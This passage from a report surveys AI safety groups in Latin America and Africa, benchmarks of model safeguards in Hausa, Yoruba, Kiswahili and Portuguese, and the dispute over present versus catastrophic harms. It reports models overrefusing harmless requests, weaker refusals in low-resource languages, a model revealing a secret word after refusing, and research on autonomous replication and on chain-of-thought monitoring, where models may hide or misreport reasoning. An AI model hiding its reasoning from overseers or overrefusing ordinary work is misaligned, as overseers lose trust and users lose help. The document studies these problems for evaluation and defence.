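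| AI Safety Brazil | São Paulo area | Community, training, help with safe use of AI | Not published | Professionals and organisations that use AI |
| CEGIA | Brazil | AI governance and field-building | Not published | Legislators and officials |
| AI Safety México | Mérida and Guadalajara | Courses, research, tracking of AI rules | Six organisers for its 2026 hackathon | Students, research centres, a state government |
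| AI Safety Colombia | Bogotá | Research sprints and career support | One main volunteer organiser | Students and early-career professionals |
| Observatorio | Spain | Research in Spanish on global catastrophic risks | Not published | The Spanish-speaking world |

#### Brazil

impactRIO, the club that lost its university's support, shows best what a student group can and cannot do. In its first year, from July 2023, it taught an alignment course, an advanced alignment course and one on governance. Of the 26 people who finished at least one, only about seven were final-year students or graduates, so most were years away from a job. Rio is a good place to look for talent, because at least two schemes pay for medallists from scientific olympiads to study there. However, the organisers could name only about five Brazilians who worked full-time on AI safety. They found it hard to persuade students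 already doing good research on AI to change subject, since nobody at the university could supervise a thesis on safety. A similar club at the University of São Paulo had started at the same time and seemed inactive a year later.

AI Safety Brazil works with a wider public. *Comunidades & Organizaciones* describes it as the country's largest AI safety network, without giving a number, and says its training covers bias, ethics, alignment and systemic risks. The network also tries to persuade organisations to adopt safe practices. A hospital or bank would find that easier to understand than a seminar on loss of control, but a group that takes on so many topics will have trouble covering any of them in depth.

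CEGIA, the Centro de Estudos em Governança de Inteligência Artificial (Centre for the Study of AI Governance), is the group most clearly aimed at the state. Apart Research's *HackTalk* describes CEGIA's director of strategy, Luis Enrique Urtubey De Césaris, as working on Brazil's framework AI bill, the creation of a Brazilian AI safety institute and international coordination. He also advises BAISH on its plans for governance work. Araújo advised building a record first, but CEGIA went ahead while the bill was still before Congress, when legislators most need advice. It is unclear whether they have taken any of CEGIA's advice.

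The crowded Brazilian debate is a difficulty for all three. A Brazilian who had worked on the effects of AI for about three years complained in 2026 that it mixed European-style regulation, national strategy, disinformation and the rules for social media. This person wanted to help occasionally but felt overwhelmed, and thought this was because the government had not made clear what it wanted from AI. A small group with one precise request may do better in these conditions than one with a broad programme.

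#### Mexico, Colombia and Chile

AI Safety México is an all-volunteer group. Before choosing its subjects, it surveyed existing Mexican work, found that most of it was about AI security and governance, and started there. It has adapted safety courses to Mexican conditions, and a project called VIGÍA follows the country's AI rules. In early 2026 the group's members met to discuss the International AI Safety Report and pick out what mattered most from a Latin American point of view.

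The group's best results so far are its contacts with institutions. Judges for its part of the June 2026 hackathon, which drew 65 people, came from the Jalisco state government and from research centres in mathematics, computing and geography. A state innovation centre provided the room in Guadalajara. The group says that these institutions have "engaged with this work since", which could mean anything from informal emails to a research agreement. None of the 65 participants had previously done or published research on AI safety. Mexico City hosted the AI Futures Fellowship two years earlier, but there is no sign that the fellowship left a local group for anyone to join.

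AI Safety Colombia depends mainly on a political scientist who organised the Bogotá part of the same hackathon in six weeks. He had a full-time job and had never attended a hackathon. There were 179 applications, and 33 people came on the first day. Speakers included a former United Nations arms investigator and a co-author of Colombia's ethical framework for AI, so the group can reach people in policy as well as students. Afterwards the organiser met participants individually and referred some to BlueDot's courses. He was also discussing a local research group on AI control, which looks for ways to stop an AI system from doing damage even if it is trying to. He wants to copy what BAISH has built, and says he is limited less by talent or money than by how much time he has on evenings and weekends.

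Chile has a member on the LANAIS board, Weibel, but no group with a public record of courses or members. None of the hackathon's 17 cities was in Chile, though one was Santa Cruz, Bolivia. The Chilean government had signed all three summit texts by 2025, so government interest in AI safety does not by itself produce a community. One person who had looked at careers in the field for young Chileans thought that most of them strongly preferred to work on local projects. The same person judged, with regret, that the best opportunities were in the United States, China, Britain or the European Union, which gives students who agree little reason to start a group in Santiago.

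#### The Observatorio

The Observatorio studies several kinds of global catastrophic risk, including AI, and publishes in Spanish. This makes it useful to the region, because nearly everything else a newcomer to AI safety reads is in English, and an official in Lima or Bogotá is more likely to finish a report written in Spanish. It is less useful in Brazil, where people read Portuguese. Its base in Spain gives it a presence in Europe but keeps it far from the ministries it writes about. It is unclear how many people there work on AI, or whether any Latin American government has acted on its advice.

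### Training without institutions

In 2026 a Brazilian researcher mapped Latin American work on catastrophic AI risk for the EA Forum, and judged that the region offered training but lacked the senior researchers, lasting institutions and dependable funding to follow it. No university had a technical safety laboratory with academic posts and its own computing power. Weekend projects therefore never grew into research programmes, and the training mostly led people to institutions in richer countries. The researcher considered Buenos Aires the strongest centre and listed Condor Camp and the AI Futures Fellowship among the programmes that had not lasted.

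The map also sorted the region's efforts by aim. Some help Latin Americans join existing foreign institutions, and others build separate capacity, such as a regional language model. A few try to adapt foreign methods so that they suit the region and are also useful elsewhere, the approach the author preferred. BAISH mainly does the first, judging by where its members have gone.

BAISH's own account matches the map on staffing. Its 16 volunteers can each give only limited hours, and it says it is held back by a lack of seniority and time. It has hired a part-time operations lead and some community managers, but the directors pay them out of their own donations. In mid-2026 it was trying to raise money for its first full-time senior role, and it said the most likely cause of failure would be not finding the right person.

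The map's assessment of institutions is a little too harsh. Sergio Abriola, one of BAISH's advisers, is an adjunct professor in UBA's computing department. The syllabus for his course there, *Fundamentos modernos de Artificial General Intelligence Safety* (Abriola, 2024), covers how AI systems might form goals and distinguishes terminal goals, which a system pursues for their own sake, from instrumental ones, such as staying switched on, which help it achieve something else. The department therefore had a course on standard catastrophic-risk material, while Cape Town's African Hub was still planning its honours courses. The syllabus doesn't show how many students enrolled or whether the course will run every year, but the course is a start that volunteers couldn't have made alone.

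AISAR is at the same university and uses its researchers as mentors. They are senior in computer science but not necessarily in AI safety, and a scholar whose supervisor is new to the subject may have to rely on the foreign seminar speakers for advice on which problems matter. The programme is also funded for particular rounds and has no permanent budget. If the grants stopped, the university would still employ the mentors, but they would have no scholars to supervise.

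BAISH also lists FAIR (Frontier Artificial Intelligence Research), which it describes as an AI safety research organisation at UBA working on alignment, existential risks, governance and evaluations. The map does not mention FAIR. If FAIR has paid researchers and a budget that lasts beyond one grant, it is the kind of laboratory that the map says Latin America lacks. BAISH's short description does not cover staff or funding, so the map's judgement stands for now.

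AI Safety México and AI Safety Colombia have held well-attended events, but neither pays a researcher. The AI control group in Bogotá was still under discussion in mid-2026. BAISH wants to set up a think tank to advise Argentine politicians and research AI governance, and it had advisers for this but no money to pay anyone. Most of these groups are only a year or two old. BAISH is about as old as the Cape Town group was when it first had paid staff. It has a scholarship at the local university, but nobody is paid to run the group full-time yet.

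## Research from the regions and tests in local languages

Members of the Cape Town and Buenos Aires groups do their own research, mostly on general problems of AI safety. A larger body of work, much of it from universities, tests whether AI models behave as safely in Portuguese, Kiswahili or Hausa as in English. The results vary a good deal by language and model, and the newest models do better than the ones that first caused alarm.

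### Why safety does not always carry over from English

Developers usually build a language model in two stages. They first train it to predict text from a large collection, much of it in English but including some text in almost every widely written language. They then train it to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests, again using mostly English examples. A model can therefore learn a language in the first stage without learning in the second to refuse dangerous requests in that language.

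A model given a harmful request in another language may refuse, help, or misunderstand and produce something irrelevant. An irrelevant response looks safe in a test that counts only harmful answers, but someone asking an innocent question about medicine in that language would get an irrelevant response too.

Portuguese text is plentiful online, so a model will nearly always understand the request, and the main question is whether its training to refuse has carried over. Hausa and isiZulu have millions of speakers but far less digital text, so a model may understand enough to answer but not enough to recognise the danger, or it may hardly understand at all. The problem is presumably worse in Guaraní, an official language of Paraguay, but nobody seems to have measured it. Researchers have run shared translation tasks for Guaraní, Quechua, Nahuatl, Aymara and Mapudungun, but the Brazilian researcher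 who mapped the region's safety work in 2026 found no test of safeguards in any Indigenous language.

### Tests in African languages

*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an early warning from 2023, when researchers found that the safeguards of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, were weaker in isiZulu and other languages with little digital text. The MultiJail benchmark followed, covering ten languages including Kiswahili. According to *AfriGuard* (2026), MultiJail's test items were translations with no local setting.

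Two studies show that a simple count of refusals can be misleading. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), three models refused none of the harmful requests in Yoruba, though they had refused many in English, and GPT-4o mini's refusal rate fell by 46 percentage points from English to Yoruba. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), by contrast, a model with no extra safety training refused all 500 harmful requests in Hausa. However, an AI judge rated 96.2% of those refusals as low quality, and the model was also unhelpful on 74.4% of harmless requests. Often it had not engaged with the Hausa at all. Poor command of the language accounts for much of both results.

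In the Yoruba study, Gemini 2.0 Flash understood English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin well and gave few harmful answers in any of them, so better comprehension does not necessarily make a model more dangerous.

Akinode and colleagues, half of them in Montreal and half at a Microsoft research laboratory, handled the comprehension problem by counting off-target answers separately. Their benchmark, TukaBench, has 986 test items in each of seven languages: Amharic, Chichewa, Hausa, Igbo, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and Yoruba. Some items are translations from an established English benchmark, corrected by native speakers. Others came from people in Nigeria, and translators changed the places and institutions to suit each language. An AI judge, GPT-4.1, labelled every response. The table gives the percentage of responses of each kind, with the African figures averaged over six languages because the isiXhosa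 results were incomplete.

| Model | Harmful: English | Harmful: African | Refused: English | Refused: African | Off-target: English | Off-target: African |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all models | 15.8 | 17.2 | 78.1 | 62.7 | 6.1 | 20.1 |
| GPT-4o | 16.5 | 23.5 | 79.0 | 60.7 | 4.5 | 15.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8 | 9.3 | 90.7 | 83.1 | 3.5 | 7.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9 | 32.6 | 81.0 | 43.4 | 5.0 | 24.0 |
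| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.9 | 7.5 | 80.7 | 79.9 | 8.4 | 12.6 |

On average, models refused less in African languages, mainly because they more often lost track of what was being asked, and harmful answers barely rose. But models differed widely. Claude Opus 4.8 refused almost as often as in English, while Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model from the same company, gave more than twice as many harmful answers. Cheap services tend to run on smaller models, so Haiku's result may be closer to what many users in Lagos or Lilongwe would experience.

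GPT-5.2 did much better than GPT-4o, and it did about as well in Kiswahili as in English. On the items that originated in Nigeria, 16.0% of its Kiswahili responses were harmful or off-target, compared with 16.9% in English and 43.1% in Amharic. Akinode and colleagues suspect that the Amharic results were worse because models break the Ge'ez script into many more fragments than the Latin alphabet. The team had used GPT-5.2 to filter out items that were too easy, so this part of the test was probably harder for it than for other models.

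Setting mattered as well as language. When the team adapted the standard items to African settings but kept them in English, GPT-4o's harmful answers rose from 3% to 23%. Some of the rise may come from the rewriting, since the adapted items are not exact equivalents of the originals. Even so, a developer who tests only translations of American examples will probably underestimate the failures.

The figures also depend on the accuracy of the judge model, GPT-4.1. Three native speakers in each of six languages checked a sample of 1,500 responses, and GPT-4.1 matched their majority label 65% of the time. Agreement was 80% in Kiswahili but only 57% in Amharic, and newer judge models did only slightly better overall. Judge errors could therefore easily account for the small rise in harmful answers. The evidence for the rise in off-target answers is stronger, because native speakers also found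 many of them in Igbo and Amharic.

Several related projects appeared at about the same time. *LSR* (2026) compares refusals in English with refusals in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and other West African languages. Its code is ready for Inspect, an open-source testing tool, so a laboratory could add it to existing tests fairly easily. *UbuntuGuard* covers ten African languages and tests the filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. *AfriGuard* includes such a filter, built for ten combinations of country and language. Another proposed benchmark would cover 25 African languages. Two years earlier, very little work of this kind existed for any of these languages.

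### MiJaBench

In *Safety Is Not Universal* (2026), Brito, Rios and colleagues at the Federal University of Goiás, in central Brazil, asked which groups a model protects. They noticed that safety benchmarks usually put all hate speech into one category, so a model could score well overall while doing badly on hate speech against a particular group, such as disabled people.

The MiJaBench benchmark has 43,961 test items in English and Portuguese. It covers 16 minority groups, with 13 in the English part and nine in the Portuguese part, and some appear in both. Its developers began with about 2,000 hateful texts for each group in each language, taken from separate English and Portuguese collections because an insult in one language may mean nothing in the other. An AI model turned each text into a request intended to draw out hateful content. The requests used the same mix of styles for every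 group, so differences in the results should come from the group named.

The team ran the items through 14 models and collected 615,454 responses. Three AI judges voted on whether each response was safe, and the vote agreed with human experts on 90.5% of a sample of 2,112. The main measure is the defence rate, the percentage of safe responses. Within a single model, it varied by up to 42% between groups.

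For each of the seven groups in both languages, the table shows how many percentage points the defence rate was above or below that language's average.

| Group | English | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | +12.29 | +4.91 |
| LGBTQIA+ people | +6.50 | +3.10 |
| Muslims | +4.89 | +2.11 |
| Jews | +1.24 | +4.38 |
| Women | −3.35 | +0.53 |
| Native peoples | −2.10 | −1.13 |
| Disabled people | −8.05 | −4.07 |

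The groups rank in much the same order in English and Portuguese, with Black people best protected and disabled people worst, but the gaps between them are generally smaller in Portuguese. Brito and colleagues suggest that models learn the emphases of American public debate from English text and apply them less strongly in other languages. The source texts and the sets of groups also differed between the two languages, which could explain some of the narrowing. The finding concerns unequal protection in both languages and does not prove that models are less safe in Portuguese overall.

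Larger models were usually safer on average but more uneven across groups. In the Qwen family, going from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) raised the defence rate from 2% to 16%. The larger model's rate was 31% for Black people, but only 7% for people with mental disabilities and 8% for people with physical disabilities. Some of this increase in unevenness is a mathematical effect, because the rate cannot vary much between groups when a model fails 98% of the time. Size alone does not determine safety, since a Llama model with about one billion parameters reached 36%, ahead of GPT-4o mini at 28%.

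The team also tried to fix the problem by retraining the small Llama model on pairs of responses, teaching it to prefer a refusal from Gemini to its own harmful response. They left Native Americans out of the training, but the model's defence rate on requests about them still rose from 32% to 73%. That suggests the model had learned something more general than a list of protected groups. But MiJaBench has no harmless items, so the model may also have started refusing innocent questions about Native Americans. The items are also synthetic, and the models include GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which were already old when the study came out. The experiment is worth repeating on current models, with harmless questions added.

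Spanish has no safety benchmark of this size, according to the 2026 map, though there is a smaller test of stereotypes with a Latin American emphasis. The map also reports finding no systematic safety tests of LatamGPT, an open model coordinated by a Chilean centre and trained by partners on text from across the region.

### Kenya's part in the joint tests

Singapore led the network of safety institutes in the joint test that included Kiswahili, which was meant to improve evaluation methods. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated more than 6,000 test items from English into nine languages. The items covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to get round safeguards. Singapore ran them on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and each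 institute had people check the responses in its own languages.

Responses counted as acceptable if they were both safe and relevant. Across the languages, one model averaged 85.1% acceptable responses and the other 73.7%. Every language came within about 10 to 15% of English, a gap the report describes as slight. This gap is much smaller than the one in the Yoruba results, probably because the institutes chose mostly better-resourced languages. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points in some categories. A Kenyan business that chose the lower-scoring model would have been considerably less safe, and could not have learned this from the English results.

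Kenya's institute wrote the Kiswahili section. Its annotators found replies that mixed Kiswahili with English, replies that just repeated the question, and refusals that included part of the forbidden answer anyway. In one case the model said it would not reveal a secret word, then revealed it. The AI judge also made mistakes, such as failing to count a reply that opened with "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't") as a refusal, an error any Kiswahili speaker would have caught. Each language had only one full run and most had few annotators, so the percentages are rough, but the annotators' examples are still useful.

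Kenya had a larger role in the second joint test, which was held in July 2025 and covered AI agents. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) report in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that Kenyan staff built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Only one other non-lead institute contributed new tasks. A lead institute ran Kenya's tasks and scored them with its own tools, and there is no record of Kenya running a model in either exercise. Automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya was one of the countries best able to notice the errors in Kiswahili, but it had little control over the scoring.

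Money alone does not explain this arrangement, since Canada, a rich country, also has no record of running models in the exercises. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the documents cannot show whether either country wanted to. Wiaterek had already argued for an African task force to test models, so she came to the subject with a view. Still, the record of who ran what is fairly clear, and it weakens the hope that language testing would bring Kenya into the network on equal terms.

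### A poster in Hausa

Testing a model in Hausa requires test items in Hausa, and teaching people about AI risks requires words for those risks. In 2026 a public health worker in northern Nigeria described translating an AI safety flyer for schools and community spaces. She had to translate "deepfake" with a sentence describing an image or recording altered so that a person seems to say or do something they never did. She found no equivalent for "prompt" in the sense of an instruction to an AI system.

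She borrowed words and approximated, and often the meaning did not come across. Replacing a word with a sentence would be a small nuisance in a research paper, but this was a poster for a 14-year-old to read while walking past. Unfamiliar terms also build on one another, so someone who does not know what a prompt is will struggle to understand a warning about malicious prompts.

She concludes that communities without the vocabulary are excluded from both the discussion and the protection. That goes a little far, since a filter can block a fraudulent message whether or not the recipient has a word for it. Her argument is more persuasive for harms that people must spot themselves, such as a faked recording of a local politician. English speakers learned the word "deepfake" from the news fairly recently. Hausa has more than 60 million native speakers and a large broadcasting audience, so its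 speakers could adopt terms in the same way, but somebody has to choose the terms and use them consistently. She wants funders to treat translation as safety work and pay for it accordingly.

She also wrote that nobody was testing the safety of models in Hausa, although *LSR*, which did so, had appeared in March. Such research was evidently not reaching the people in northern Nigeria who had the most use for it.

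Translators of benchmarks face a milder version of the same problem. Prompts about Japanese celebrities made little sense elsewhere, so the institutes concluded that literal translation was not enough. Akinode and colleagues could not rely on Google Translate for Yoruba's accents and tone marks, so they switched to another system, and native speakers then corrected the text. This work is slow and needs people who know both the language and the subject.

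### Papers from Cape Town and Buenos Aires

Most of the research in the two cities is unrelated to language. The Cape Town team's bounties for the British institute concerned what AI agents can do unsupervised. Du Toit's later work is about one such ability, autonomous replication and adaptation, which is an agent's ability to obtain money or computing power, copy itself to new machines and cope with obstacles along the way.

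A full test would require an agent to carry out many steps in a realistic setting, which is expensive to build and run for every new model. Du Toit looks for proxies, which are cheaper tests used in place of the full one. A proxy is worth using only if models that do well on it also do well on the real task. The dangerous error is when a model fails the proxy, perhaps over a trivial detail, but would have passed the full test. Researchers therefore have to run both tests on at least some models before they can trust the proxy alone. This work suits a small team because a good proxy saves money for everyone who tests models. Du Toit presented it at an evening where another member, Brendon Chikavanga, spoke about steering a language model by "editing a single thought".

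In Buenos Aires, BAISH members have written about monitoring models' reasoning. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A person or a second model can read it for signs of trouble, such as a plan to cheat on a test, without access to the model's internal workings. But the method depends on the text being an accurate record of how the model reached its answer, and a model might reach an answer one way and write down another. Training that penalises bad thoughts could also teach a model to leave them out of the text. Researchers need to learn how far the reasoning can be monitored and when monitoring fails.

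Other papers from the group are about debate, a proposal for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a less knowledgeable judge, human or AI, decides who won. The hope is that finding the flaw in a false argument is easier than working out the truth alone. If one system falsely claims that a piece of code is safe, for example, the other only has to point to an unsafe line, which the judge can check. The method fails if a false argument is too complicated to refute in the time available, or if the judge prefers the more fluent speaker. Experiments therefore compare how often the judge is right with and without debate.

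BAISH members have also worked on predicting human preferences by combining several AI judges, making tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk more reliable, and finding weaknesses in a proposal for a moratorium on superintelligent AI. Much of this work was done at Apart's hackathons or appeared in conference workshops and preprints (papers released before peer review). Some of it has co-authors who are established researchers abroad. The range is impressive for a volunteer group, but a few days' work can test an idea only lightly, and a workshop paper is weaker evidence than a study that others have repeated.

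### Is language where the regions can contribute most?

The Latin American map suggests that the region's most globally consequential safety work may be work that requires native command of its languages and contexts. The evidence for this need is fairly strong in African languages. AI judges are unreliable in Amharic and Igbo, so people have to read the responses. The work can also take little computing power. Adan and colleagues report that Sunbird AI, a Ugandan group, used only about 20 hours on advanced processors for one speech recognition study. The subject appeals both to people who worry about present harms and to those who fear catastrophe.

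The argument is weaker for Spanish and Portuguese, which models handle well. Latin America's clearest advantage would be in languages such as Guaraní, in which safety testing has not started.

Native speakers also live in many places. Researchers in Montreal and at Microsoft made TukaBench, and the safety institutes evaluated Telugu and Hindi without an Indian member institute. The gap in the better-resourced languages may close as developers add more text, which would leave Kiswahili testers with less to find. Nothing in the Cape Town or Buenos Aires papers suggests that researchers there would do better work if they switched from agents or debate to translation. Language testing looks like the easiest way for researchers in the regions to do something others cannot do as well. That is a good reason to fund it, but not to expect most of them to do it.

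Hardly any of this work is backed by a permanent laboratory. Adan and colleagues studied 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025, and all of them ran on grants, free credits from cloud companies or other temporary resources. One benchmark relied on five separate short-term sources of computing. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years, but no dedicated computing power has been publicly documented. Even MiJaBench came from a university centre that mainly works on immersive technology, with money from a Brazilian science ministry programme.

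A lack of computing power is not always the obstacle. A study of fetal ultrasound scans from five African countries ran on a single consumer graphics card. Researchers in Barcelona led the study, and the African hospitals supplied images while others did the design and analysis. Benchmarks also need someone to rerun them whenever a new model comes out, and few groups in either region can pay a person to do that.

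## The dispute over which harms come first

Around Ghana's presidential election of December 2024, a self-described youth organisation used ChatGPT to write comments on its own social media posts. OpenAI banned the accounts and reported the activity in February 2025. Segun and colleagues list it among uses of AI to sway African elections but cite no evidence that it changed any votes.

The evidence from Latin America is vaguer. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) reports alarm over AI surveillance of journalists, politicians and activists in Latin American countries, without naming the countries or describing a case. Results from MiJaBench, the Brazilian benchmark, are more specific. The models it tested in Portuguese protected disabled people less well than Black people, Jews or women.

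The introductory courses used in Cape Town and Buenos Aires mostly teach people to worry about a machine escaping human control, but the present harms do not depend on that happening. Some critics think this teaching makes those harms worse by drawing attention away from them. Others think safety researchers are right to worry but test for the wrong things.

### The displacement argument

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres are the best-known critics of talk about AI causing human extinction. Gebru's research concerns present harms. In 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini found that software for guessing a person's sex from a photograph misclassified up to 0.8% of light-skinned men and up to 34.7% of dark-skinned women.

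When the Future of Life Institute published its open letter on AI risk in March 2023, Gebru and her co-authors replied through DAIR (2023), the research institute she founded. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic images, but thought fearmongering overshadowed them. They wrote that longtermism "ignores the actual harms" of systems already in use, and that the letter addressed none of these harms, including worker exploitation and data theft. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, an American nonprofit, said the letter's focus on long-term risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now".

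The argument for putting present harms first is roughly as follows. Legislators, donors and journalists can deal with only a few problems at a time, and human extinction is a more gripping subject than a loan application rejected by an algorithm. Technology companies have little reason to object, since a future danger does not require them to change anything today and makes their products sound powerful. Attention therefore shifts away from people whom existing systems already treat badly, many of them in poorer countries.

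Gebru and Torres went further in a paper on what they call TESCREAL, an acronym for seven overlapping beliefs that include transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that could do most intellectual work) to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. They argue that the people behind this drive use the language of safety to avoid accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, for which safety protocols are possible.

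Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative, and an idea's origins cannot show whether it is false. But the criticism does apply to the groups in the two regions, since ILINA and Condor Camp both grew out of longtermism and donors close to effective altruism funded them. Its practical conclusion, that companies should stop trying to build AGI, is also less hostile to those groups than it sounds, because many people who fear extinction would welcome that.

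### Testing the claim

Talk of extinction might draw public concern, government attention, or money and people away from other harms. Only the effect on public concern has been tested in a proper experiment.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people. Participants read five news headlines with short lead texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in the answers would come from the subject. Across the three studies, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

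Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in one study they slightly raised it. People also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, regardless of which headlines they saw.

In the second study, however, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for multiple comparisons, this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the third and largest study did not replicate it. This is weak evidence, but the findings are slightly less uniform than the paper's title suggests.

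Hoes and Gilardi recruited 9,300 participants in the United States and 1,500 in Britain through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers, and balanced the samples for ideology and gender. No participants were in Africa or Latin America. By 2024 many Americans had read a good deal about bias and deepfakes, and five headlines were unlikely to displace what they knew. People who have heard little about AI may be influenced more by the first account they encounter. Abungu and colleagues cite a survey in which Brazilians and South Africans trusted AI more than people in rich countries did, and Brazilians trusted it far more than they understood it. A frightening headline might make such readers warier of every kind of AI harm, or make a biased loan app seem trivial. The experiment would cost little to repeat in São Paulo or Nairobi.

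The study also measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines, and did not examine what officials do. The Bletchley summit's focus on frontier models offers some support for Gebru and Torres on this point, but catastrophic risk also received less attention when the Paris summit moved towards adopting AI. Concern about present harms seems to have competed with enthusiasm for AI at least as much as with fear of it.

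Donors who want to prevent an AI catastrophe would probably not otherwise have paid for a campaign against police cameras in Kampala. It is more plausible that work on catastrophic risks draws researchers away from present harms, particularly in the two regions, where few researchers have the skills for either. An engineer in Cape Town who spends a year studying whether AI agents can copy themselves is not spending it on credit scoring. That is a loss only if the engineer would otherwise have chosen credit scoring, and no one has counted how many would have.

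In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that talk of extinction has not produced sustained public mobilisation, and that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that the results support this. Organisers who want good attendance would do well to start with harms that people recognise, whichever risk the organisers themselves consider gravest.

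### Model risk and deployment risk

In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026), Liz Orembo argues that safety institutes test for one sort of danger and miss another, though she accepts that fears about frontier models are legitimate and deserve serious attention. Orembo works at Research ICT Africa and serves on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy.

Model risk is danger from what a model can do, such as deceiving its testers, helping to make a biological weapon or acting without human control. Deployment risk is danger from how and where an institution uses a model. Orembo's examples of deployment risk are a credit-scoring system that shuts out informal workers, a digital identity scheme that citizens cannot meaningfully refuse, and an automated welfare system with no appeal. A model could pass every test for model risk and still harm people in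 these ways, because the tests do not cover the lender, the ministry or the people affected.

She also argues that safety rules written in rich countries take for granted such things as working courts, data protection authorities with real powers, reliable electricity and a press able to expose failures. If a law makes lenders publish how their credit models work, a journalist may find a problem, a regulator may investigate and a court may award damages. Where these institutions are missing, publishing the same information may change nothing.

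Orembo's strongest evidence concerns language. She cites the preliminary report of a United Nations scientific panel, which found that machine translation had turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides" and confused categories of disease. Her other examples are general types of harm with no country or date given, so they illustrate her argument more than they prove it.

The two categories of harm overlap more than she allows. Testing the model in that language before release could have caught its confusion of antibiotics with insecticides. Weak safeguards in Yoruba matter to people worried about terrorists using chatbots as well as to people in Ibadan, because anyone can type a request in Yoruba. Testing in African languages therefore reduces both risks, which is a good reason to do it early.

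A welfare system that allows no appeal would be unjust even if it used a simple and perfectly accurate formula, and the remedy is a right of appeal. Orembo wants a regional safety institute under the African Union, which would pool scarce experts and test imported systems in local conditions. That would help with faulty translation but do little for people who can't appeal welfare decisions. She is more convincing when she says the institute should include civil society groups, since they often encounter such harms long before anyone reports them officially.

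### Five measures for Africa

Segun and colleagues deal with the dispute by defining safety widely enough to include both sides. Their paper proposes five measures:

- **A human rights approach.** Governments would hold AI systems to standards such as privacy, non-discrimination and free expression, make those who build and use them accountable in law, and give affected communities a say.
- **An African AI safety institute.** It would test models developed in Africa, study large-scale risks there, and try to obtain enough computing power to evaluate frontier models.
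- **Public literacy.** This would include jargon-free online courses in several languages, lessons in schools and vocational training, and campaigns that teach people to question what they see online.
- **An early warning system.** Software and people with local knowledge would look for deepfakes and coordinated disinformation on social media, messaging services and radio. Benchmarks in more than 25 African languages would show how well it worked.
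- **An annual African Union forum on AI safety and security.** It would involve all 55 member states and have an initial mandate of at least ten years. It would publish a yearly report on incidents, draft model regulations, and negotiate as a bloc with technology companies.

Negotiating as a bloc is the most promising of these ideas. Malawi alone has little to offer OpenAI or Google in return for better safeguards in Chichewa, while 55 countries together might have enough customers to get a response from the companies.

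The early warning system is the riskiest proposal. Software that scans messages for "incendiary narratives" is a surveillance tool. Segun and colleagues write that many African leaders have a poor record of tolerating opposition, but do not say who would control the software. EthicsLab's *AI Safety in Africa* (2025), an account of a University of Cape Town webinar that June, raises the question of how anyone could build such detection systems without reinforcing surveillance. At the webinar, Segun presented an earlier list of five proposals that included enforcing laws. The August paper replaced enforcement with the forum. This is a pity, because Segun and colleagues also write there that poor enforcement of data protection laws leaves Africans exposed to predatory lenders.

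The wide definition includes existential risk, but in practice the measures put other harms first. Only the institute's evaluations of frontier models would deal directly with AI that escapes human control. The paper's discussion of "loss of control" in Africa is mainly about autonomous drones and about armed groups seizing military technology.

At the same webinar, Jantina De Vries objected to the broad definition from the opposite direction. She asked whether ethics loses its critical edge once people treat it as part of safety. They may start to see political problems as technical ones, or think that preventing harm is the same as achieving justice. Gebru's facial analysis results illustrate De Vries's concern. An engineer who reduced the error rate for dark-skinned women to 0.8% would have fixed the safety problem as many engineers define it, but would also have given the police a better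 tool for finding those women at a protest.

### The case for caring about highly capable AI

Abungu and colleagues start from future AI systems and work back to present conditions. In 2024, they expected highly capable AI, meaning AI that could do economically valuable work at least as well as people, to arrive within five to ten years. They give six reasons why Global South countries should care about it.

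The economic reason is that many of these countries have grown by offering cheap labour. If AI does the work more cheaply, companies will bring that work home and automate it, and poorer countries will lose export income. Some current evidence supports this. Segun and colleagues report an industry estimate of almost two million digital workers in Kenya, and say a chatbot at the telecoms company MTN has already affected the number of call centre staff.

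Autonomous weapons could make armed conflict more frequent and more destructive. They spare the attacker's own soldiers, which removes one political reason not to start a war. Armies and militias would not need to build such weapons, because foreign sponsors already supply them. Abungu and colleagues point to accusations that Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates have sent drones and other arms to the factions in Sudan.

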